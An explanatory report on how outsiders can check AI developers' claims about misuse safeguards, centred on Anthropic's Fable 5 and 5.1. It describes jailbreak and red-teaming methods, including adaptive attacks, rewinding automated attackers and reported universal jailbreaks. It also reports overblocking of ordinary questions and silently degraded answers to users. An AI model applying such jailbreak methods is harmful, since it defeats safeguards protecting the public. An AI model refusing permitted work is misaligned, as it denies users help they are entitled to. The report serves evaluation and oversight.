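# Verifying AI developers' claims about the robustness of misuse safeguards

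## Misuse safeguards and what outsiders cannot see

Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting seriously harmful help from an AI system. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, because general-purpose models now have real skill in these fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which has been on general release since September 2026, gives the company's own judgement that, without safeguards, the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon.

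A developer that calls its safeguards robust is claiming that they hold against people who deliberately try to defeat them, whatever those people's skill, time and money. Regulators and customers have little way to check such a claim, partly because there is no single safeguard to check. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, sorts safeguards into three kinds: system safeguards limit what a person with access can obtain, access safeguards keep people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Developers layer these safeguards, an approach that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls "defense in depth", in which no mechanism is perfect alone but the combination makes misuse very difficult.

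### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1 to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays.

Before the model sees the request, access rules determine which safeguards apply. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted people and organisations. In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covered earlier models, Anthropic disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological and chemical classifiers, that a few hundred other users held exemptions, and that its product for classified US government networks did not require those classifiers. Our user has an ordinary account, so all the safeguards apply.

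The next safeguard is the model's own training. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and this usually stops a blunt demand for ransomware, but it doesn't always work. On the company's standard set of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas and is not limited to weapons, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer 94.67% of the time with no other protection, and 99.53% of the time with the consumer app's standing instructions added. Those requests make no special effort to get past the training, which works much less well against people who do. Anthropic wrote in February that many highly effective, widely known techniques get around refusal in most of today's models.

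Because of that weakness, developers use classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. In Fable 5.1, the cyber classifiers work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines that traffic, along with the probe's result, and determines whether to block the conversation.

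Ransomware is easy to classify as misuse, but much security work is dual-use. Attackers and defenders do the same things, so the developer has to choose where to draw the line. In a post on Fable 5, the June 2026 predecessor of Fable 5.1, Anthropic listed four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as writing exploits, low-risk dual use such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as fixing known bugs. The classifiers aim to block the first two categories. They also deliberately block a lot of low-risk and even benign activity as a "safety margin" that Anthropic can widen or narrow. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how its reporter set off the safeguards in launch week by typing "What is protein?"

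When a safeguard blocks a request, most interfaces pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model with its own refusal training, on the reasoning that Opus can give an attacker less help. In the June system card for Fable 5, Anthropic explained that its apps switch models automatically and notify the user, while the programming interface for software developers returns an error with a reason unless the developer has opted in to the switch. According to the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback to another model. Understanding AI reported that Fable 5 at first silently gave worse answers to people who wanted help building frontier AI models, a safeguard unrelated to weapons, and that Anthropic made this visible only after protests.

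If a user disguises a request and gets an answer anyway, the remaining layers work after the fact. Offline monitoring searches past traffic for signs of misuse, and it can use slower and better tools than a live classifier because nobody is waiting for a reply. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much this monitoring contributes. In February Anthropic reported that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring for biological and chemical misuse because the results were not actionable enough, yet in the summer it listed offline monitoring among the layers around Fable 5's cyber classifiers. Human investigators also look for organised abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm.

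The last sanction is an account ban, though a banned attacker may come back under another name. Anthropic reported on its transparency page that it received 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. The low success rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviewers were hard to persuade. The figures also cover every kind of violation.

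### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and its most important feature is how much it unlocks. Anthropic describes a jailbreak as minor if it unlocks only requests within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor, though it had also set the safety margin used to make that judgment.

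Developers' assurances tend to concern universal jailbreaks. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic stated that over 1,000 hours of outside bug-bounty work on Fable 5 had produced none, but noted that the AI Security Institute had made progress toward one. The argument for this focus in the case of biological weapons is that Anthropic expects a non-expert to need months of work and dozens of queries spread over weeks, so a jailbreak that unlocks one answer or works for an afternoon would not help them much. Many jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse, which matters a great deal to someone who cannot spot the errors.

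Anthropic concedes that it is unsure about this, because an attacker might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August Risk Report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argues that weapons projects have bottlenecks, and that a group stuck on just one of them might need only one good answer. The disagreement is about who the attackers are. Universal jailbreaks are the right thing to worry about if attackers start with almost nothing, but a narrow jailbreak could be enough for those who already have most of what they need. Testing the model cannot show which kind of attacker is more common.

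The case for looking mainly at universal jailbreaks is even weaker in cybersecurity. Breadth is one of four factors in Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. The others are how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero for breadth, but assessors can raise its overall grade if the output is dangerous enough in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. One such output can do damage at once, without months of laboratory work.

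### What the developer knows and a regulator does not

Information asymmetry means that one party to a transaction or regulatory relationship knows relevant facts that the other does not. The usual example is the seller of a used car. With misuse safeguards, the developer has almost all of this advantage.

The developer knows every test it ran, including those it never published. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. A reader who learns that one team of attackers failed cannot tell whether it was the only team or the least successful of several.

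The developer also knows where its classifiers' thresholds are set. Anthropic has published long lists of what it intends to block, but its diagram of the safety margin has no numbers. Two systems could fit that diagram and differ considerably in what they let through.

Details of known weaknesses are more sensitive. In February Anthropic reported that its bug bounty and outside testers had found jailbreaks in the biological and chemical classifiers, and that it had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It did not say how many jailbreaks there were or how long the delays lasted. It also redacted one entire safeguard and one of its eight threat scenarios, citing public safety. That is reasonable, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details should stay confidential. Developers therefore can't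 safely close the gap between what they know and what outsiders know by publishing everything.

Only the developer can search its traffic logs for misuse. The public reads the case studies that the developer selects, which cover only the misuse it caught. Outsiders don't know how much it missed, and the developer doesn't fully know either.

Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic has repeatedly altered its biological and chemical classifiers, by its own account to make them more robust and to cut costs. It says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before a significant change goes live. A regulator with test results from last spring would not learn of most such changes unless the company mentioned them.

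### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists divide such asymmetries into hidden information and hidden action. An insurer faces hidden information when it sells a policy without knowing how healthy the applicant is, and hidden action when it cannot watch how carefully a customer drives once insured. For safeguards, the hidden information is how strong they are when a regulator or customer accepts them. The hidden action is whatever the developer does afterwards, such as moving a threshold, granting exemptions, running less monitoring, or leaving a reported jailbreak unfixed for a month.

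Hidden information and hidden action call for different remedies. A good enough test can uncover hidden information, but it can do nothing about what a developer does after the test. There are ordinary commercial reasons to expect some weakening of safeguards, because blocked customers complain and classifiers cost money to run, while attackers who get through have every reason to keep quiet.

A change that Anthropic announced itself shows how this looks from outside. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had retrained the classifier and that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing. Doctors and students gained from this, and nothing suggests bad faith. But Anthropic said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use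 research content, and gave no figure. Results from June are weak evidence of how the August classifier performs under attack.

A failure that came to light the same month fits neither category, because the developer did not know about it either. According to the August Risk Report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no routine review could have caught the gap.

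Anthropic used one of its models to search the old transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The February Risk Report had rated the risk from biological and chemical misuse "very low" while the gap was open, and Anthropic has since revised that rating to "low". A regulator who questioned the company in February would probably have received an honest but wrong answer. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

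### Three questions and two kinds of rule

Anyone who has to rely on a developer's claim about its safeguards therefore needs answers to three questions.

Whether a test was fair depends on who attacked the system, how long they spent, what access they had and which configuration they attacked. A configuration is the exact combination of model version, classifiers, thresholds, monitoring, access rules and product that a user encounters. Many results in the Fable 5.1 system card come from the model with its production safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure the model's capabilities, but it doesn't measure how well the public version is protected.

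Even a fair test can mislead if the developer publishes only the favourable part of the result or leaves out the other tests.

The system now in use may differ from the one that was tested, even if the product's name hasn't changed. In June, blocked biology questions to Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. Deliberate updates can change the system, and so can accidents like the contractor flag.

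Regulators can write two kinds of rule. A process requirement specifies what a developer must do. For example, the AI Security Institute recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly after release, and a law that made this compulsory would be a process requirement. An outcome requirement specifies the result a developer must achieve. The institute also suggests that developers turn their usage policies into statements of what safeguards must prevent, such as users carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. A law that required safeguards to prevent such attacks would be an outcome requirement, and a developer whose safeguards failed to do so would be in breach however diligently it had tested them.

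## What a robustness claim says and what testing can show

No test result would contradict the statement "our safeguards are robust", so nobody can check it. If a researcher gets past the safeguards, the developer can reply that the researcher was unusually skilled, attacked an old version, or got an answer that was not really dangerous. Any of these replies may be fair, but the developer picks one after seeing the result. To make the claim checkable, the developer has to rule out such replies in advance by specifying the configuration, the harms covered, the attacker's skill and budget, the measure of success and the date.

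### The parts of a checkable claim

Developers protect against some harms more than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow group of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Its safeguards might fairly be called robust for those biological requests, but hardly for the others.

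A robustness claim must also specify the attacker just as precisely, because safeguards that would delay a novice for months might delay a professional for only an afternoon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) assumes a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Definitions of success also differ, even for the same term. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a method that anyone can apply to any question to get the answer an unguarded model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI's comparison of leading models, counts a method as universal if it works on at least 75% of the test requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. A method that works on 80% of those requests meets the second definition but not a literal reading of the first.

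Timm and colleagues carefully documented the configuration and dates of their tests. They sent their requests through each company's programming interface, so their results do not directly describe the consumer apps. They recorded how much reasoning each model did before answering, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. They also reported when they tested, which for Fable 5 was the week of 13 July 2026. The date matters because Anthropic announced its retrained biology classifier less than four weeks later, so the July result concerns the older classifier.

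A claim about the future also needs an end date. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of a prediction that an attacker will guess a six-character bank password. Without a deadline, nothing can refute this prediction, because it might still come true later. One correct guess would refute the opposite prediction, that nobody will ever guess the password, but nothing could confirm it. A deadline would make it possible to settle either prediction.

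With these parts in place, an imaginary developer could replace "our safeguards are robust" with something like this:

> Between 1 and 28 September 2026, twenty paid specialists attacked version 3.2 of our model through the public chat app, with the same classifiers, thresholds and account rules that every customer had. They worked separately, and each had 80 hours and $30,000. None found a reusable method that produced useful answers to at least 75% of our 72 test requests about biological weapons, as judged by two outside biologists. We ran no other test of this kind on this version. We expect the result to hold against attackers of similar skill and budget until 31 December 2026, and we will withdraw the claim if we change the configuration.

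An outsider with enough access could check every sentence of this claim except the last, and could check that one in January. This precision makes the claim much narrower. Someone who breaks the same model through the programming interface, or gets help with a cyberattack, has not refuted it. Herley similarly distinguishes meeting a list of security goals, which people can observe, from being secure, which they cannot. Even if a system meets every goal on the list, an attacker can cause harm by doing something the list does not cover.

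### The UK institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for producing such a claim and the evidence for it. First, the developer states its requirements. It should use its usage policy to specify what the safeguards must prevent, and say which attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. Second, it writes a safeguards plan that lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards it intends to use. It may withhold commercially sensitive details from some readers, and the plan does not cover protection against theft of the model.

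Third, the developer documents the evidence, which can come from red-teaming the whole system or single components, running fixed sets of requests, or automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. Fourth, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and writes down why. The institute suggests having outsiders critique this justification and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

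The order of the steps matters because a developer that has written down its requirement before testing cannot easily adjust it to fit the result. But the steps do not determine how much resistance is enough, and a developer could follow all five with a very weak requirement. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this gap, covering which measurements to use and what threshold on them corresponds to a given level of risk. Its answer is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a collaboration between the institute and outside researchers.

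### From test results to a level of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to defend the claim that, with safeguards, the model adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year.

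Specialists in the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order they like, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got the model to fulfill after a given amount of time. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, since red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts.

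The developer then feeds the curves into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. For any scenario, yearly risk is

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model.

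Safeguards change *p(t)* by making a novice's requests take longer. If the novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r/Q* days on an unguarded model and *r/Q + E(r)* days on a guarded one, where *E(r)* is the evasion time estimated from the red-team curves. This calculation assumes that the novice has the same chance of success at the end of either period.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a novice needs 40 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 80. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get all 40 answers by a factor of ten, even though anyone who persists still gets every answer.

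An estimate made before release will go out of date, so the imaginary developer adopts three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps red-teaming after release and lets the testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as real attackers would. It corrects any dangerous trend within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. Both figures depend on the example's settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary.

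The safety case is useful partly because it shows how much of the argument does not come from testing. The red-team results support one branch of the argument. Other branches require that no other important route to harm exists, that the requests are representative, and that the estimates in the uplift model are cautious. The evidence listed for each of these is largely or wholly "expert assessment". The testers must also be at least as capable and motivated as real novices, so Clymer and colleagues would hire for skill, pay large bonuses for success, and exclude anyone with shares in the company.

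Another branch requires that the safeguards stay in place. The example's evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. Neither would have revealed an accident like Anthropic's contractor flag.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model. They also accept that the method is hard to justify when an attacker needs only a few requests or can cause harm faster than the developer can respond, and a good part of the cyber threat falls into these categories.

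### One success and many failures

One working universal jailbreak refutes the claim that a system has none, but failed attacks cannot prove that claim. Even after a thousand failures, a method nobody has tried might work. Herley describes this asymmetry as general to computer security, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, using 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations of known techniques. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had made the same model help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also co-authored the July report, which had warned that its result did not guarantee security. The two findings are compatible because the July test excluded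 methods that adapt to the target, a limit that a headline reading "no universal jailbreaks found" would have left out.

Whether a successful jailbreak refutes a robustness claim depends on how strong the claim was. If a developer says that finding a jailbreak takes a specialist more than 80 hours, a jailbreak found after 300 hours is consistent with the claim. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer graded claims like this one to absolute ones, particularly since the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

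### The arithmetic of failed attacks

Failed attempts set a limit on how weak a safeguard can plausibly be, and the limit is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be *(1 − p)³⁰⁰*. This equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The usual shortcut for estimating this bound, the "rule of three", is to divide 3 by the number of failures.

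Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying is likely to get through. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is *0.99¹⁰⁰*, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The table shows the same calculation for larger tests, assuming that the true success rate equals the upper bound.

| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Attacker succeeds within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
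|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

These figures are pessimistic, since the true rate could be zero. Still, a developer that wants to promise that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding needs about 30,000 test attempts that all fail. Software can make that many, but a team of human experts would struggle to.

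The calculation also assumes that all requests are equally well protected, which is unlikely. Suppose one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is again 1%, but an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding, while an attacker who tries all 100 requests is certain to succeed once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets the chance of success vary between requests, and treats fresh requests and repeated attempts at one request as separate cases. If a developer publishes only the average, readers cannot tell how much the success rate varies between requests.

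Repeating the same request matters in testing because models choose their words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a request once may answer it on a later try. It is still unclear how many of the extra successes found this way are real, since more sampling may also produce more incoherent answers that the grader wrongly counts as successes.

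Testers also have to decide what counts as success over several tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts two rules, one that requires an attack to work at least once and another that requires it to work every time. For an attack that works half the time, ten tries give a success rate of 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The first rule suits an attacker who needs only one good answer and will recognise it. The second better fits a novice who cannot tell good answers from bad and has to rely on the method throughout a long project.

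Grading errors loosen the bound further. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human judgements, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that miss rate, 300 jailbreak attempts all recorded as failures support an upper bound on the success rate of about 1.3% instead of 1%.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

All of this assumes that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Real attackers read each refusal, work out what triggered it and change their approach. If an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure raises that chance by 0.1 percentage points, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance stayed at 0.1% per attempt, that figure would be about 10%. A test of 300 unrelated first attempts would probably find no successes.

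A defence can stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive methods, which repeatedly try an attack, observe the response and improve the attack. These methods got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. For two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also held a competition with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including those in which the fixed attacks had never worked.

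The result does not carry over directly to a commercial product. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself, not in layers, and several of the 12 were designed against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. They also deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power. On a commercial system, an attacker who learns from refusals needs many of them, and each one gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. Bans and monitoring may therefore be more effective than they appear in a test of single requests, because they limit how much an attacker can learn.

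Researchers disagree about what robustness should mean. Nasr and colleagues follow the tradition in computer security of judging a defence against the strongest attacker, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day. Clymer and colleagues think a delay has value if it lasts longer than people who would do harm are willing to keep trying. The second view seems better for judging risk from novices, provided that they have to find the jailbreak themselves. If an expert posts a jailbreak online, a novice can evade the safeguards almost immediately, which is why Clymer and colleagues have their red team look for jailbreaks that other people have already found.

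A developer can allow for learning by letting its testers adapt too, but it then has to count people instead of attempts, because one person's attempts are no longer independent. In the imaginary claim above, twenty specialists each tried for 80 hours and failed. The sample size is twenty, even if they sent tens of thousands of messages between them. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar specialists who would succeed in 80 hours is about 14%. If the true share were that high, a second group of twenty would contain at least one success 95% of the time.

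### What the common measures leave out

The easiest measure to obtain is the success rate on a fixed set of prompts. Anyone can rerun the prompts on a new version, which makes the measure good for detecting a safeguard that has stopped working. But it is a poor guide to how the safeguard will perform against attackers who adapt, and the prompts become outdated. Nasr and colleagues note that many such sets reuse attacks that worked on earlier models, and a developer may have trained its new model to resist those attacks. The rate also depends heavily on how testers sample and grade the answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a change in the evaluation procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

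The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is a better measure of what an attacker faces. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that the time its experts needed to find a biological jailbreak had risen 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes an increase from minutes to several hours. That is a large improvement, but several hours is not long for a determined group, and the proportion alone would not have shown this.

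Hours of testing are also hard to compare, because what testers can do in an hour depends on their skill, their tools and what they already know about the safeguards. A total such as the 1,000-plus hours of outside testing that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 could mean five people working for months, who have time to learn, or hundreds trying for an evening, who bring more ideas. If testers find their first break after 1,000 hours, that figure measures how long the safeguard took to break. If they find no break, it only shows how long they tested.

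The cost of finding a break puts human and automated attacks on one scale, and readers can compare that cost with an attacker's budget. Timm and colleagues calculate it from the price of each query, how often attacks succeed, how many of the successes are distinct, and how many trials an attacker needs to be confident that a method is reliable. Their figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual costs. Where the search found no breaks, the rule of three gives a minimum cost. This minimum was the same for every such model and type of harm because it reflects the size of the test, so it cannot be used to rank those models.

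Cost and hours also measure only what the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend, while the next person may need no money or time to find it. Neither measures how much harm the jailbreak allows, which developers grade with different rubrics that are often unpublished. The curves in the example safety case reflect harm better because they plot useful answers against time, but they require a large, motivated red team and still depend on the choice of requests.

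### A system that refuses nearly everything

A developer could respond to all this by blocking every request that touches on biology, chemistry or computer security. The success rate of harmful prompts would then be zero, and if the block were complete, experts would never get past it, however much time and money they had. The model would also pass the example safety case, because a model that helps nobody adds no risk and the top-level claim doesn't cover usefulness.

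In practice the measures give different results, because a system can refuse often without refusing reliably. A crude filter that reacts to biological vocabulary would block a student's question about what a protein is, along with every bluntly worded request in a fixed test set, but it might miss a dangerous request in plainer language. It would score perfectly on the test set, yet a competent red-teamer might break it within an hour. Frequent refusals of harmless questions are therefore poor evidence of robustness, even if they make the system seem strict to users.

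When heavy blocking works, tests that measure only resistance give a developer no reason to reduce it. Herley argues that security measures tend to accumulate because a new attack can justify adding one, but no observation can prove that one was unnecessary. Every reported jailbreak is a reason to widen the safety margin, but a year without one is only a weak reason to narrow it, since the margin may have prevented jailbreaks.

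By contrast, a developer can easily measure how often its safeguards block legitimate users. It can run a fixed set of ordinary questions from students, doctors and security staff through the same configuration in the same month and count how many are blocked. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether a better robustness score came from a more accurate classifier or from a lower threshold for blocking. The imaginary developer's claim therefore needs one more sentence: "In the same four weeks, this configuration blocked 31 of 1,000 ordinary questions from biology students and clinicians."

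## Developers' reports of their own tests

Most public evidence about misuse safeguards comes from documents that developers write about their own products. A system card accompanies a major model release and describes how the developer tested that model. A risk report covers all of a company's models and safeguards and estimates the overall danger. Anthropic uses each system card to explain how the new model changes the assessment in its last risk report, instead of writing a new report for every model.

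Little of this material covers attacks on safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has more than 300 pages, of which about four describe attempts to break the cyber safeguards. In *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute counted two pages on external evaluations in the previous year's 122-page card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, although Anthropic had also written a separate 25-page report on its safeguards.

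### Where the developer has discretion

The developer chooses the attacks. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote offensive cyber tasks, such as building ransomware, and made them easy enough that its older models could usually complete them. This was sensible because if testers could not get Fable 5 to do a task, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

A different test can make the same safeguards look useless. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful requests, Fable 5 gave a harmless answer 96.94% of the time with its classifiers on. Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers, scored 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the requests concern subjects the classifiers do not cover, which probably explains why the test showed no benefit from them.

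The developer also decides who attacks the safeguards and what access they get. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, hired several outside firms, and worked with the security company Gray Swan on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find.

The developer then decides what counts as success. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation whenever a safeguard blocked it. This attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, because some tasks were simple and dual-use. A chart caption in its launch post gives the example of encrypting files on a remote server. That is a fair point, but it also makes the drop from 57% to 5% weaker evidence of improvement, because some of the drop may come from the wide safety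 margin around borderline work rather than from better resistance to serious attacks.

Testing can always continue, so the developer chooses the cutoff for the results it reports. A report that covers only the first three days of testing will omit a jailbreak that takes two weeks to find. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June while the UK's AI Security Institute was still attacking its safeguards.

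Finally, the developer decides what to publish and whether to correct it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log that lists later corrections, including new values for a health benchmark that the company had misconfigured. Readers have no similar list of the tests that a developer ran but did not report.

### The launch claims for Fable 5

Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to the system card, the figure comes from a public contest in which participants mostly attacked a different model, Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. The second-stage classifier was the same, but the probe had to be trained separately for Opus, using the same training data.

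The hours are also an estimate. By 5 June the contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed to represent "on the order of 1,000 hours" of effort. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so either most attempts were quick or the estimate is low. Participants had no access to the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block, which the automated attacker in Anthropic's own tests and many real attackers could do.

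Two attempts produced jailbreaks, each for a single task, and Anthropic described both tasks as among the simpler and more dual-use. A smaller private contest targeted Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. If those submissions had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.15% per submission. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 submissions would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

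The bounty is therefore reasonable evidence that a crowd working by hand did not find a universal method against a system closely related to the product. Readers cannot check how many people took part, how skilled they were, how Anthropic converted attempts into hours, or how the judges decided which attempts had succeeded.

Anthropic next claimed in the post that outside organisations had also failed to find a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", although the UK institute had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Agentic tasks are those in which the model takes a series of actions, such as running programs, instead of only answering a question. The institute's own account, included in the system card, is more informative. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting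 software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

"Progress towards one" is accurate, but it omits that the institute already had a working jailbreak for single questions. Whether that jailbreak was universal depends on the definition. In the post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present", and the institute's method clearly did not meet that definition. It might have qualified under a definition based on the share of single questions answered, such as FAR.AI's 75% rule, but the institute did not report that share. The institute also warned that the time its testers needed was not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness,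 because they had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

Three days later, when Anthropic took the model offline, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that "no testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". It left out the launch post's qualifications about long agentic tasks and the institute's progress. Nothing in the public record shows that the new claim was false, since the institute had not announced a universal jailbreak. But it is broader than the claim in the launch post, and Anthropic published no new test results to support the change.

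Anthropic also wrote in the statement that thousands of hours of testing had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". The published evidence for this comparison is thin. The tests with the automated attacker compared Fable 5 only with Anthropic's own models. An unnamed outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques without success and rated Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust it had tested, but the card does not list which other companies' models, if any, were in that comparison. The institute had expressly declined to make a comparison. Anthropic also cited users' complaints about overblocking as a sign of the safeguards' strength, but these are weak evidence for the reasons given earlier.

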